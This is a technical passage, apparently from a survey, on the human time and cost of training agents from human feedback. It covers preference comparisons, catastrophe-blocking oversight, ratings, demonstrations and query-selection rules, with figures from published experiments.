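In a 5,500-query run, contractors saw 11,000 clips of 25 steps each, or 275,000 steps, which is 0.55% of the 50 million steps the agent took. At 15 steps per second, the clips contain 5.1 hours of play. The contractors spent about that long answering, so they did not get through the clips much faster than real time.

Christiano and colleagues describe the reduction in human feedback as roughly three orders of magnitude, but the factor depends on what one counts. The agent took about 180 steps for every step that a person saw, and about 9,000 steps for every answer. Answering took 5.5 hours, about 1/170 of the 926 hours it would take to watch all the play.

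The five-hour estimate for 5,000 labels assumes 3.6 seconds per answer. Ibarz and colleagues later budgeted 750 labels an hour, or 4.8 seconds each, and mrahtz needed an hour for 500, or 7.2 seconds each. Depending on the labeler's speed, 5,500 answers would therefore take between 5.5 and 11 hours.

The earlier figures of $36 for five hours of labour and $25 for a day of computing use 2017 prices, with labour at the US minimum wage of $7.25 an hour and a machine with 16 processors and one graphics chip rented for about $700 a month. At the same wage, the 700 answers for a robot task cost about $5. At mrahtz's pace, an Atari game would cost $80 in labour, more than three times the cost of computing. Neither total includes failed attempts or the researchers' own time. Christiano and colleagues omitted the cost comparison from the conference version, along with their conclusion that reducing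 queries further was bringing diminishing returns.

### When a person must watch every action

A human can teach an agent what good play looks like by reviewing about half a percent of its behaviour. But this is too little when a single mistake during training is unacceptable, because the mistake may happen in the 99.45% that nobody sees. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues studied this case in *Trial without Error* (2017), where a human had to watch everything the agent did.

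In their method, the agent proposes an action and a person decides whether to allow it. If the action would be catastrophic, the person blocks it, the game receives a safe action instead, and the agent is penalized. Two of the researchers did this job, watching every frame for the first 4.5 hours of training while the game ran slowly enough for them to react. The researchers then trained a classifier, called the Blocker, on these decisions, and it took over for the remaining 12 to 24 hours at full speed. They set it to block an action even at a fairly low estimated risk, accepting some false alarms to let no catastrophe through.

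Nothing in an Atari game is really a catastrophe, so Saunders and colleagues stipulated one for each of three games:

- In Pong, the agent must not move its paddle close to the bottom of the screen.
- In Space Invaders, it must not shoot its own defensive barriers.
- In Road Runner, a chase game, it must not lose a life on the first level.

They chose accidents that a last-moment correction can prevent, so the overseer only had to recognise that an accident was about to happen and needed no skill at the game.

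Agents caused more than ten thousand catastrophes in each game without oversight. Oversight eliminated catastrophes in Pong and Space Invaders, and the agents still learned to play well. In Road Runner, where agents can die in more varied ways, oversight cut the death rate fifty-fold, from 0.005 per frame to 0.0001, but did not reach the goal of zero.

Penalties without blocking did not work as well. In all three games, agents that were penalised for each catastrophe but not blocked never completely stopped causing them. In Pong, this was because the agent forgot how bad the forbidden zone was as it kept learning, and had to enter it again to relearn this. Protection therefore has to last as long as the agent keeps learning, which is far longer than any person can watch. A trained Blocker can take over from the person. The one for Pong also worked on agents with different designs, including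 one that had previously learned to seek out the forbidden zone, so the same few hours of labelling could protect all of them.

Saunders and colleagues estimated the human time with a simple formula:

*C* = *t* × *ρ* × *N*,

where *t* is the time a person needs per observation, *N* is the number of catastrophic examples the Blocker needs for its training, and *ρ* is the number of observations the person has to watch for each catastrophic one. In Pong, *t* was 0.8 seconds, *ρ* was 166 and *N* was 120. The product is 15,936 seconds, or 4.4 hours.

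This is nearly as long as people spent on 5,500 comparisons for a whole Atari game, yet it taught only that the paddle must stay away from one part of the screen. The estimate was also favourable, because a fresh agent blunders into the forbidden zone often and so supplies examples quickly. After 200,000 frames, the Pong agent had learned to avoid the zone, and *ρ* rose to about 100,000. If the agent had been that careful from the start, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken

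0.8 × 100,000 × 120 = 9.6 million seconds,

which is about 110 days around the clock, or 67 forty-hour weeks. A more competent agent can thus be more expensive to oversee, since the person spends more time waiting for the mistakes that the Blocker has to learn from.

Harder games would take years to oversee. Saunders and colleagues considered Montezuma's Revenge, in which the player explores many rooms, and supposed that every fatal fall from a ledge counted as a catastrophe. An agent might need 100 million frames to reach all the rooms with ledges, and they estimated that a person would need at least a year to oversee that many frames. Even at 0.1 seconds per frame, which they considered the limit of human speed, the work would take 69 forty-hour weeks. At the pace of the Pong experiment, it would take two and a half years without a break.

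The best term in the formula to reduce is *ρ*, because *t* can't go below a tenth of a second and *N* can't fall far if the Blocker must be almost perfect. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021) deliberately lowered *ρ* in *Look Before You Leap*, where agents had to avoid obstacles or boundaries in simple simulated control tasks. During the labelling phase, they withheld the penalty for hitting an obstacle so that the agent would not learn to avoid it, and they started some episodes close to the obstacle. They also made each judgement trivial by labelling only the collision itself as unsafe, which took about 0.1 seconds.

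Even so, the oversight took about three hours for a sliding puck and a reaching arm, and about five hours for a four-legged robot, which at that pace covers 180,000 observations. Christiano and colleagues had taught a similar four-legged robot to walk with 700 comparisons, in less than an hour. Moreover, deliberately provoking accidents is acceptable only in a simulator or somewhere else they do no harm. Xu and colleagues suggested using records of past accidents instead, which would save human time wherever such records exist.

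### What makes a task expensive

The number of answers a task needs depends partly on how often a clip contains something worth judging. If an agent scores on average once every 1,000 steps, a 25-step clip has about a 2.5% chance of including a score, and in 95% of pairs neither clip includes one. A simulated overseer would call those pairs ties, leaving only about 270 of 5,500 answers to show what earns points. The reward model can still learn something from ties, and Christiano and colleagues report that ties never made up a large majority of the simulated answers in their games. But rewards are much sparser in some other games, such as Montezuma's Revenge, where Ibarz and colleagues found that comparisons alone produced no progress.

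Montezuma's Revenge is also hard to explore, and asking more questions does not solve that problem. If the agent never reaches the key or the next room, no pair of clips can teach the reward model that reaching them is good. A theoretical result in *OPRIDE* (2026) expresses the same limit for agents that learn from fixed recordings. Leaving out logarithms and constants, the gap between the learned policy and the best possible one is at most

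√(*C*/*N*) + √(*d*/*K*).

Here *K* is the number of queries and *d* measures how complicated the possible rewards are. *N* is the amount of recorded behaviour, and *C* is larger when the recordings contain little of what the best policy would do. Quadrupling the queries halves the second term but leaves the first unchanged. The formula gives an upper limit on the error that is too loose to predict how many queries a particular game needs.

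The two terms help to explain why the 2017 robot tasks needed few queries. Their true rewards are simple functions of distances, positions and speeds, and even a clumsy robot moves slightly left or right, so almost any pair of clips shows a difference that a person can judge. An Atari reward model has to learn from images which events matter. As in Enduro, people can partly make up for an agent's poor exploration by preferring clips in which it nearly succeeds, but only if it gets close enough for them to notice.

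When people cannot tell from a clip which play was better, asking more similar questions may not help, because most of the extra answers will be guesses. On Qbert, 5,500 human answers were too few for the agent to pass the first level, although the same number of simulated answers was enough.

Rare but serious errors require the most feedback. The careful Pong agent attempts a forbidden move about once in 100,000 frames, so the 275,000 steps shown in an Atari experiment with 5,500 randomly chosen pairs would contain about three such attempts. The Blocker needed 120 examples to learn even this very simple rule. Finding that many in random clips would take about 240,000 comparisons, or 240 hours of human time at 3.6 seconds each.

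## Which kinds of feedback cost the human least time

All the counts so far are for choices between two short clips. A person could instead score each clip, sort clips into groups, play the game for the agent to copy, or add a reason to each choice. These kinds of feedback take different amounts of time and give the reward model different amounts of information, so counting queries isn't enough to compare them. A useful comparison measures how well the policy performs after a given number of minutes of human time.

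### Scores and comparisons

*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) points out that researchers favour comparisons partly because they assume people find them easier than absolute scores. Christiano and colleagues gave this as their main reason for using comparisons. They found that people could give consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores, especially on the robot tasks and the new behaviours, but they published no measurements of this.

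"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" also tested perfectly accurate scores. A simulated overseer supplied the exact total reward of each clip, and the reward model learned to predict that number. On the robot tasks this worked much worse than comparisons, although a number contains far more information than a choice between two clips. The likely reason is that the size of the rewards varies a great deal, which makes the exact numbers hard to fit. In Atari, where the experimenters reduced each reward to little more than its sign, neither scores nor comparisons were consistently better. No person gave a score in these tests, so they don't show how long scoring takes.

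*Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning* (White, Wu and colleagues, 2023) compared how quickly people rate single clips as good or bad and how quickly they choose between two clips. Twenty participants unfamiliar with the simulated robots spent 30 minutes on each task, in random order. They gave 14.03 ratings a minute (4.3 seconds each) and 8.7 choices a minute (6.9 seconds each). A rating or a choice provides at most one bit of information, so ratings could provide about 60% more information in the same time. On the cheetah robot, a choice took more than twice as long as a rating, mainly because the two clips were often very similar.

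With equal human time, ratings trained the cheetah about as well as comparisons did, and the swimmer at least as well. Both methods taught the hopper to do a backflip. White and colleagues also report that ratings did better than comparisons among the best three of the seven participants on each task, but this is weak evidence because the best participants were chosen afterwards. One participant's ratings produced a cheetah that failed badly.

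One person may rate a clip "good" that another would rate "bad", a problem that comparisons avoid. White and colleagues handled this by sorting the rated clips by predicted reward and placing the boundary between "good" and "bad" so that the share above it matched the share the person had called good. Strict and generous raters can then both train a sensible reward model. The adjustment doesn't help if the same person becomes stricter during a session. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), eight people often gave different ratings to stretches of behaviour with similar true rewards. Even so, policies trained on their ratings were only slightly worse than policies trained on simulated ratings.

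A finer scale can help up to a point. When one of the researchers rated the cheetah on scales with two to eight levels, three to seven levels worked better than two or eight. White and colleagues suggest starting with ratings, which can train the reward model to recognize when both clips in a pair are bad, and using comparisons later to separate clips with the same rating. For simple robot tasks, coarse ratings appear to use people's time at least as well as comparisons do. The case against scores is stronger when people have to give precise numbers.

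### How long a clip should be

Christiano and colleagues found that comparing two still images saves almost no time over comparing two short clips, because people need a while to understand the situation however short the clip is. Beyond a certain length, the time per answer grows roughly in proportion to the length of the clip.

Longer clips improved the reward model more per clip but less per frame. Until clips are long enough that people start taking longer to answer, extra length adds almost no human time and makes each answer more useful. Past that point, doubling the clip roughly doubles the human time but less than doubles the usefulness of the answer. Christiano and colleagues therefore chose the shortest clips for which answering time had begun to grow in proportion to length, which were one to two seconds long.

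The researchers also trained the robots on comparisons of single frames. With the same number of labels, the results were much worse than with clips, and matching them would have taken significantly more comparisons. They did not run this test in Atari, where their reward model needs several consecutive frames, but noticed that people often found longer Atari clips easier to compare because of the added context.

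### Judging many clips at once

If people spend much of their time on each answer understanding the situation, they might save time by judging similar clips together. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes an interface that arranges clips in a circular chart with similar behaviour side by side. The user picks two groups, such as robots lying still and robots crawling forward, and says which is better. The program turns each answer into as many labelled pairs as there are clips in the larger group.

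Ten people with experience of reinforcement learning trained the hopper with this group interface and with ordinary pairs, spending 21 minutes on each. The group interface yielded 87% more labels, with errors in 10.8% of them compared with 12.8% for ordinary pairs. The trained robots earned an average reward of 1,043 with the group interface and 648 with ordinary pairs, and the reward was higher with the group interface in seven of the ten cases. With so few participants, the difference in reward was not statistically significant. Participants also found the group interface more mentally demanding. They had 30 minutes of training with the tools beforehand, longer than they spent giving feedback with either one.

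The extra labels are less useful than labels from separate answers. In simulations where the program chose the groups and every method received the same number of labels, group comparisons produced worse policies than ordinary pairs. Kompatscher and colleagues also tried labelling every pair between the two groups, which gives many more labels, but the policies often got stuck in poor behaviour. Group comparisons can still be a better use of time because they produce labels faster. The researchers themselves taught the hopper a double backflip with 1,032 labels in 34 minutes, or about two seconds per label.

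An earlier system produced larger savings under more favourable assumptions. In *Time-Efficient Reward Learning via Visually Assisted Cluster Ranking* (Zhang, Carroll and colleagues, 2022), users circled groups of similar still images on a map and ranked the groups. Group rankings took 1,330 seconds of human time instead of 3,345 to match the best result from single-image comparisons for a reaching arm, and 1,800 instead of 12,489 for a cheetah standing on its head.

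Most of these runs used simulated people. Zhang and colleagues based the time per ranking on short sessions with real people, and assumed that each ordinary comparison took three seconds and was always right. That assumption favours the ordinary method, but using still images puts it at a disadvantage, because each comparison of clips provides much more information. The time saved relative to comparing clips is probably smaller than these figures suggest.

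### Demonstrations in nine Atari games

A person who can do the task may teach the agent more by performing it than by judging the agent's attempts. Ibarz and colleagues combined the two methods in nine Atari games. Six came from the 2017 experiments. In the other three, Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, an agent has great difficulty finding rewards by exploring alone. The expert tester had recorded three to nine episodes of each game.

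The researchers compared budgets of 6,800, 3,400, 1,700 and 1,133 labels. At 750 labels an hour, these would take a person about 9.1, 4.5, 2.3 and 1.5 hours. In most runs, a simulated overseer provided the labels.

The agent first learns to imitate the demonstrator, raising the estimated value of the demonstrator's action above the alternatives by a fixed margin. It then plays, and the annotator compares clips of its play. Because of the imitation, the play already includes situations that an agent starting with random actions would rarely reach. Once the reward model has learned from these comparisons, the agent trains on the demonstrations again, this time with the rewards that the model predicts. The demonstrations stay in the agent's memory permanently, so it keeps learning from them as it practices.

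Demonstrations can also supply labels without any further human work. With the largest budget, the annotator first compares 500 pairs of clips. The program then matches each of these 1,000 clips with a random clip from the demonstrations and records the demonstration as better. This produces 1,000 more labels, which would take a person 80 minutes to provide. The labels are accurate only if the demonstrator plays better than the agent.

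The scores below come from runs with 6,800 simulated labels, except in the last column, where the agent trained on the game's true score. The demonstration times are calculated from the length of the recordings at 15 steps per second.

| Game | Demonstration time | Comparisons only | Comparisons, demonstrations and automatic labels | True score and demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeamRider | 43 minutes | 3,000 | 4,100 | 5,170 |
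| Breakout | 12 minutes | 100 | 85 | 310 |
| Enduro | 47 minutes | 1,600 | 1,200 | 1,930 |
| Hero | 37 minutes | No gain from more labels | 35,000 | 106,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 20 minutes | No progress | 3,000 | 4,640 |
| Pong | 20 minutes | 19 | 19 | 11 |
| Private Eye | 12 minutes | No progress | 52,000 | 42,500 |
| Qbert | 84 minutes | 5,800 | 14,000 | 21,800 |
| Seaquest | 64 minutes | 1,000 | 500 | 12,400 |

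Adding recorded play helped most in games that are hard to explore. On Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, comparisons alone achieved nothing, even with nine hours of labels. Learning became possible with the addition of 20 minutes of recorded play for Montezuma's Revenge and 12 minutes for Private Eye. A person could answer only 250 comparison queries in the time it takes to record 20 minutes of play.

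On Qbert, agents with demonstrations and the smallest feedback budget did better than agents with the largest budget and no demonstrations. They took 2.9 hours of human time, including recording the demonstrations, instead of 9.1. Across the games, Ibarz and colleagues found that demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance.

Half of the demonstrations worked about as well as the full set, so recording only half would save another 42 minutes on Qbert. Even a fifth of them, usually a single episode, improved performance significantly.

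Agents that learned from both demonstrations and comparisons beat agents that only imitated demonstrations in every game except Private Eye, and in six games they did so with every amount of feedback tested. In Private Eye, adding comparisons made performance much worse unless the program also generated labels automatically.

#### When demonstrations do harm

In Enduro, the demonstrator averaged only 641 points, which agents easily exceeded without demonstrations. With demonstrations they scored lower, because training kept pushing them to imitate a weaker player. When Ibarz and colleagues gradually removed this pressure to imitate, scores rose in Enduro but fell in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. The right amount of imitation therefore depends on how good the demonstrator is compared with the agent.

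Automatic labels can mislead an agent, as they did in Breakout. A good player knocks a hole in the wall of bricks and sends the ball behind it, where it scores many points. The demonstrator never did this, so the automatic labels favoured play without the trick, and performance suffered. But a weak demonstrator does not always do harm. The demonstrator lost at Pong by an average of eight points, yet agents trained on those recordings won almost every point.

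The claim that demonstrations halve human time comes mainly from experiments with simulated labels. Ibarz and colleagues also hired contractors to label runs with demonstrations at the two largest label budgets. Human labels worked about as well as simulated ones in most games, better in BeamRider, and clearly worse in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong. In Montezuma's Revenge, the contractors penalised deaths, which the game's score does not, and the agent became passive.

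The calculation also treats an hour of expert play as equal to an hour of labelling. It leaves out the practice that made the tester an expert, whereas a contractor can start comparing clips after a few minutes. Outside games, demonstrations can be physically tiring. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), twelve people who taught a robot by answering comparisons rated the physical demand at 3.8 on a standard workload questionnaire. In a separate study, twelve people who corrected a robot by moving it with their hands rated the physical demand at 31.7.

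### Counting minutes instead of queries

In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026) measured how long people took to give several kinds of feedback. They taught a simulated car to cover as much of a racetrack as possible without driving onto the grass. First they trained a network on recordings of 600 drives until it could imitate the game. A person then drove in this learned simulator for five minutes, making some mistakes on purpose, and the program cut clips from those drives for people to judge.

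The simplest feedback was a label marking a single moment as good, neutral or unsafe. The other kinds were choices between two clips, with or without the option of a tie, and choices that came with a reason.

| Feedback | Seconds per answer | Answers used for the best car | Answering time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label on a single moment | 1.66 | 2,205 | 61 minutes |
| Choice between two clips | 7.09 | 500 | 59 minutes |
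| Choice, ties allowed | 7.36 | 500 | 62 minutes |
| Choice with a safety reason | 7.88 | 500 | 66 minutes |

Learning from labels on single moments takes more than four times as many answers as learning from choices, but almost the same amount of answering time, because each choice here takes 4.3 times as long as a label. Counting queries ignores this difference. For a choice to be worth asking for, the system has to learn 4.3 times as much from it as from a label.

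The choices were worth the time because they produced better cars. Kazantzidis and colleagues found that, from 20 minutes of feedback onwards, cars trained with any of the choice-based methods scored considerably higher than cars trained with single-moment labels.

#### What a reason adds

For the choices with reasons, the program first asks whether each clip is safe. It asks for a preference only if the person calls both clips safe. If only the first is safe, the program stores the strongest possible label for it, (1, 0). If both are safe and the person prefers the first, it stores a weaker label, (0.75, 0.25). The reward model therefore learns a larger difference in reward between a safe clip and an unsafe one than between two safe clips.

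Giving a reason added only half a second to each choice with ties allowed, or about four minutes over 500 answers. After 40 minutes of feedback, cars trained with reasons went onto the grass clearly less often than all the others. They also slowed down for bends and covered less of the track than cars trained on choices with ties. Reasons made the driving safer but slower, so they are worth the extra four minutes only if the person wants safety.

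Teaching took much longer when the road had more hazards. With potholes and other cars on the road, the researchers used 1,500 queries and each answer took 9.07 seconds, for a total of 3.8 hours. Most of the increase came from the number of queries, since each answer took only 15% longer than on the simpler track.

These times come from very few people. One person gave most of the feedback, and a second labeller's averages were similar, between 6.4 and 8.1 seconds for the three kinds of choice. The time per answer varied widely, with a standard deviation of about six seconds. The statistical tests compared ten test drives by each trained car, so they can't show how much the results would vary if the teaching were repeated. Both labellers skipped 172 of the same 600 pairs, often because the learned simulator drew something impossible or the pair was ambiguous. People spend time on such pairs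 even though they yield no label.

### Learning from hesitation

Kaufmann and colleagues found no benefit from treating quick judgements of text as a sign of strong preference, but response times have helped in other tests. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) combines response times with choices, using a psychological model of how people make decisions. In simulations based on three sets of real human data, this method learned preferences significantly faster than using choices alone.

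The gain from using response times was largest for strong preferences. If someone picks the same option nearly every time, further choices reveal little about how much they prefer it, but the speed of those choices is still informative. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) develops a training method in which small errors in the model of response times do not bias the learned reward.

### Time spent waiting

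A person may also have to wait while the computer prepares the next question. Kazantzidis and colleagues compared their approach with an earlier one, ReQueST, in which the computer constructs clips that should be especially informative. Each clip took 3 minutes and 14 seconds to construct. The safest ReQueST car needed 75 clips, so the person waited about four hours, in addition to spending 102 minutes answering. When a person instead produced the clips by driving in the learned simulator, five minutes of driving replaced the four hours of waiting.

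Even in a short session, annotators can spend more time waiting than labelling. In the human experiments of *RIME* (2024), training alternated with labelling, and the program paused whenever it needed answers. Labelling clips of the hopper took about five minutes, but each annotator had to set aside about 20 minutes in all. Halving the number of queries would save only about two and a half minutes, unless it also shortened the wait.

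## Choosing which questions to ask

A program can form almost half a million pairs from 1,000 clips, but a person has time to judge only a few hundred. Most methods so far have chosen pairs largely at random. Researchers have tried to save human time by having the program calculate which pair would improve the reward model most and whether another answer is worth asking for.

### When a question is worth its price

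*Active Reinforcement Learning* (Krueger, Evans and colleagues, 2020) changes the ordinary learning problem only by making the agent give up a fixed amount of reward, *c*, each time it asks to see the reward for an action. Rewards it doesn't ask to see still count towards its total. The agent aims to maximise that total minus the reward it gives up by asking.

*Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Schulze and Evans, 2018) gives the example of a medical trial. The two treatments are cheap, but paying doctors to evaluate the outcome costs £5,000 per patient. After 200 patients, the average results differ only slightly. At some point another evaluation is not worth £5,000, but ordinary reinforcement learning cannot account for this because it assumes that observing rewards is free.

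A smaller example shows how to calculate the value of an answer. Suppose an agent has to choose between two options 100 times. Option A always pays 0.5. Option B pays either 0 every time or 1 every time, with equal chance. An agent that doesn't know which will earn 0.5 per round on average, whatever it chooses. An agent that knows will take B if it pays 1 and A if it doesn't, and will earn on average

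½ × 1 + ½ × 0.5 = 0.75.

Knowing the answer is worth 0.25 per round, or 25 over 100 rounds, so the agent should ask when *c* is below 25. With ten rounds left, the answer would be worth 2.5.

This calculation assumes that the agent can ask before the first round. Krueger and colleagues let it see only the reward of the action it is taking, so it has to try B in round one. Trying B doesn't lower the agent's expected payment, which is the same for A and B, but the answer can then improve only the other 99 rounds, so the break-even price falls to 24.75.

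One answer is enough here because B always pays the same amount. When rewards vary, a single answer may be worth nothing even when several would be worth a lot. Suppose B pays 1 in either 60% or 30% of rounds, again with equal chance, and 0 otherwise. Its expected payment is 0.45, so the agent prefers A. If the agent tries B once and sees a 1, its estimate rises to 0.5, which is no more than A pays. Two successes in a row raise the estimate to 0.54, and the agent should then switch. An agent that looks only one question ahead would value asking at zero and never start, even though knowing B's true rate would be worth 500 over 10,000 rounds. Krueger and colleagues give this as the reason such short-sighted rules stop asking too early.

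The exact solution looks ahead to every possible sequence of answers. For *K* options and *n* rounds, the number of situations to consider grows as *n* to the power 2*K*. With two options and 10,000 rounds, that is on the order of 10¹⁶. Krueger and colleagues therefore proposed an approximate rule, under which the agent keeps paying as long as

*c* × *m* < *α* × *L*.

Here *m* is the estimated number of consecutive questions needed to change which option the agent ranks best, *L* is the agent's expected loss over the remaining rounds if it stops asking now, and *α* is an adjustable constant. In simulations of 10,000 rounds with prices of 2 and 50, this rule never quite beat the best alternative, but it worked more reliably across both prices.

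In this simple problem, the best plan is always to ask for a while and then stop for good. If a question isn't worth asking now, it won't be worth asking next round, because the agent will know no more and have less time to use the answer.

A penalty of *c* for each reward the agent observes also makes learning harder in a way that better planning can't remove. Without the penalty, the agent loses little by confusing two nearly equal options, because the worse one gives almost as much reward. With it, the agent loses *c* on every observation, however small the difference it is trying to detect. In the worst case, the total loss over *n* rounds grows as *n*^(2/3) instead of *n*^(1/2). Ignoring constants, that is about 464 instead of 100 over 10,000 rounds.

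#### Rewards that are not worth knowing

An agent can ask fewer questions by skipping those about rewards it will receive whatever it does. For example, every game of chess starts from the same position, so the reward for that position can't affect the choice of strategy.

Schulze and Evans illustrate this with two corridors. In one, the agent has no choice until it reaches a fork at the end, so it should ask only about the fork. In the other, the fork comes first and each branch leads through a series of further rewards. All of these rewards affect which branch is better, so the agent should ask everywhere. An agent that aimed only to learn the reward as accurately as possible would ask just as many questions in the first corridor as in the second.

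Two standard exploration methods fail when observing a reward carries a penalty, because the agent never asks to observe one. An optimistic agent assumes that uncertain rewards are high. An agent that uses Thompson sampling draws one plausible version of the world at random and plans as if it were true. Both agents plan as if they already knew the world, so they see no benefit in accepting a penalty for more information.

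Schulze and Evans instead had the agent simulate possible futures, including the answers it might receive. Their first version still asked questions far too rarely, because the simulated agent didn't use the simulated answers. When they let it learn from those answers during the simulation, the method came close to the best possible result on small problems.

These studies assume that a person is always available to answer immediately, which is expensive. With clips, a person can instead answer a batch of saved questions about past behaviour. Each answer can also cost very little, as in the Atari experiments of Christiano and colleagues, where a label cost about 0.7 cents at the US minimum wage. Researchers who train policies from comparisons therefore usually fix the number of queries in advance and try to choose the best ones.

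### Rules for choosing a pair

The main rules differ in what they ask the program to calculate for each candidate pair:

- **Random:** the program calculates nothing and draws pairs by chance.
- **Disagreement:** several reward models predict which clip the person will prefer, and the program picks the pairs on which their predictions vary most.
- **Entropy:** the program picks the pairs whose predicted outcome is closest to an even chance.
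- **Coverage:** the program spreads its choices out, so that every candidate resembles at least one chosen pair.
- **Expected information gain:** the program picks the pairs whose answers should most reduce its uncertainty about the reward.
- **Expected value of information:** the program picks the pairs whose answers should most improve the agent's behaviour.

To select queries by disagreement, Christiano and colleagues drew ten times as many candidate pairs as they needed and kept the 10% on which their three reward models' predictions varied most. For a robot task with 700 queries, the models score about 7,000 pairs, which takes no human time.

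Disagreement and entropy sound alike, but they can lead to opposite choices. Suppose three reward models estimate the probability that a person prefers the first clip of each pair below. Entropy is measured on the average prediction, *p*, and equals

*H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*).

The information gain is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the three separate predictions.

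| Predictions | Average | Entropy (bits) | Variance | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.107 | 0.35 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.95, 0.9, 0.55 | 0.8 | 0.72 | 0.032 | 0.14 |
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.47 | 0 | 0 |

The first two pairs have the same average, so the entropy rule ranks them equally. But in the first pair, the models' predictions conflict, so the answer will be evidence against at least one of them. In the second, all three models predict even odds, and if the clips are in fact equally good, the answer provides no information that would improve the models. The entropy rule would still choose the second pair over the third, while the disagreement rule would choose the third.

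Agreement among three models can also be misleading. They learn from overlapping samples of the same few labels, so they may all predict 0.5 because none was trained on clips like these. A human's answer would then be useful even though the measured disagreement is zero.

Even a perfect measure of information gain wouldn't show whether the information would improve the agent's behaviour. Suppose the reward models make conflicting predictions about which of two falls is worse for a walking robot. A human's answer could greatly reduce uncertainty about the reward, but it wouldn't help an agent that has already learned to stay upright walk any better. The corridor with a fork at the end has the same problem. The expected value of information solves it by counting only improvements in behaviour.

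Christiano and colleagues said that questions would ideally be chosen by their expected value of information, but left this to future work. *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) explains that calculating this value is intractable because it requires an average over everything the updated agent might do. A literal calculation for 7,000 pairs would mean training 14,000 policies, one for each possible answer to each pair.

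### Tests against random choice

A selection rule saves human time only if it beats random choice with the same number of labels. Christiano and colleagues tested this using simulated overseers and their usual numbers of labels. Choosing questions by disagreement, which they called a crude approximation of uncertainty, made performance worse on some tasks. A year later, Ibarz and colleagues found no benefit from this method in Atari games.

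The *PEBBLE* experiments gave a more favourable result on one task. Lee, Smith and Abbeel compared random choice, disagreement and entropy within a method that also pre-trains the agent and reuses its old experience. Averaged over ten runs, disagreement and entropy beat random choice on a simulated four-legged robot learning to walk. Neither helped on the simpler two-legged walker or cheetah.

Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) compared more rules on the same four-legged robot in *B-Pref*, a set of standard tests for learning from preferences. Disagreement and entropy again performed best. Coverage slowed the program down and did no better than random choice, probably because a varied set of pairs can still include many whose answers the reward model already predicts correctly.

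In one of these tests, the simulated overseer could call close pairs a tie, and the budget was 2,000 queries. The uncertainty-based rules produced more ties than the other rules but led to better agents. A tie can be informative when the reward models disagree, because it corrects any model that confidently predicted a winner.

More recent tests on robot arms also gave mixed results. *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL* reports that choosing questions by disagreement improved performance on some tasks, especially opening a drawer, and made no difference on others. The improvements show that selection can still help when the reward model has already been trained on earlier tasks, as it was here.

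Part of the explanation may be that random choice leaves more room for improvement on some tasks than on others. If random pairs provide half a bit of information each, out of a possible one bit, a perfect rule could at most halve the number of labels needed for the same information. The possible saving is therefore small on a simple walking task, where almost any two clips show a visible difference in speed. It is larger where most random pairs are uninformative, as in the 2012 car problem, where Wilson and colleagues used 50 chosen questions to match the results of more than 500 random ones.

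However, selection depends on how well the reward model can estimate its own uncertainty. In an Atari game where the agent scores in only a few clips, the useful pairs to show people would be those that include scoring. A new reward model can't pick these out because it hasn't yet learned to identify scoring, so selection is least reliable early in training, when there are few labels.

### Why informative pairs can be hard to answer

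Choosing the pairs of clips that the reward model is most uncertain about tends to produce pairs that people can't judge, because once the model has learned the obvious differences, its remaining uncertainty is about subtle ones. A simulated overseer can compare two clips even when their rewards differ by only a thousandth of a point.

The experiments in *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL* revealed this problem when real people replaced the simulated overseer. The pairs that caused the most disagreement among the reward models often looked identical to the people comparing them. For example, two clips of a robot arm might differ only slightly in its joint positions. The reward models could value those positions very differently, but a person watching the video would have no basis for choosing.

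A hard question can therefore provide less information than an easy one. If the reward model gives one answer a probability of 0.88 and the person makes a mistake 5% of the time, the reply provides 0.34 bits on average. A selection rule might instead pick a pair to which the model gives even odds, where the reply would provide a full bit if the person made no mistakes. But if the clips are so alike that the person is wrong 30% of the time, the reply provides only 0.12 bits on average, about a third as much as the easier question.

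The researchers let people skip pairs that were too difficult and mixed in more randomly chosen pairs, which were less likely to be so alike. They also let the agent train for longer between feedback sessions so it had time to produce more of its current behaviour.

Skipping a pair keeps a guess out of the training data but still takes human time. In the racetrack experiments of Kazantzidis and colleagues, both labellers skipped the same 29% of pairs. If a selection rule caused that many skips and random choice caused none, the rule would have to reduce the number of labels needed by 29% to take no more human time than random choice.

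Discarding the least useful pairs can improve training overall. In *B-Pref*, a four-legged robot performed better when its simulated overseer skipped pairs in which both clips earned little reward than when the overseer always picked a winner.

Other researchers have tried to make the clips easier to tell apart. *PB²* (2025) describes a method that trains a population of agents to explore a wider range of behaviour. Its simulated overseer answers at random when two clips earn similar rewards. If "similar" meant within 10%, a pair with rewards of 95 and 100 would get a random label. Random labels matter especially in the navigation tasks, which allow only 4 to 20 queries, because five of them would be a quarter of even the largest allowance.

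Such an overseer is more realistic than one that never errs, but it still measures similarity by reward. A person may easily see which of two robots is moving better even when their rewards are close, or may miss a large difference in reward that comes from a hard-to-see difference in one joint. Tests with people are needed to show whether a method produces clips they can tell apart.

### Newer methods and their budgets

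Research in 2025 and 2026 has improved the estimates of uncertainty, arranged comparisons like a sports tournament, and used agents to find behaviour worth asking about. In all the tests below, a program gave the feedback instead of a person.

| Method | Number of queries | Compared with | Overseer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian preference inference | 1,400 | Random pairs | Another reward model | 59.7% of test preferences predicted correctly, against 56.1% |
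| Bayesian preference inference | 3,500 | Random pairs | Another reward model | 63.5%, against 54.9% |
| Tournament-style pairing | Under 2,500 | Random pairs | A formula with random errors and ties | Random pairs needed over 17,500 to do better |
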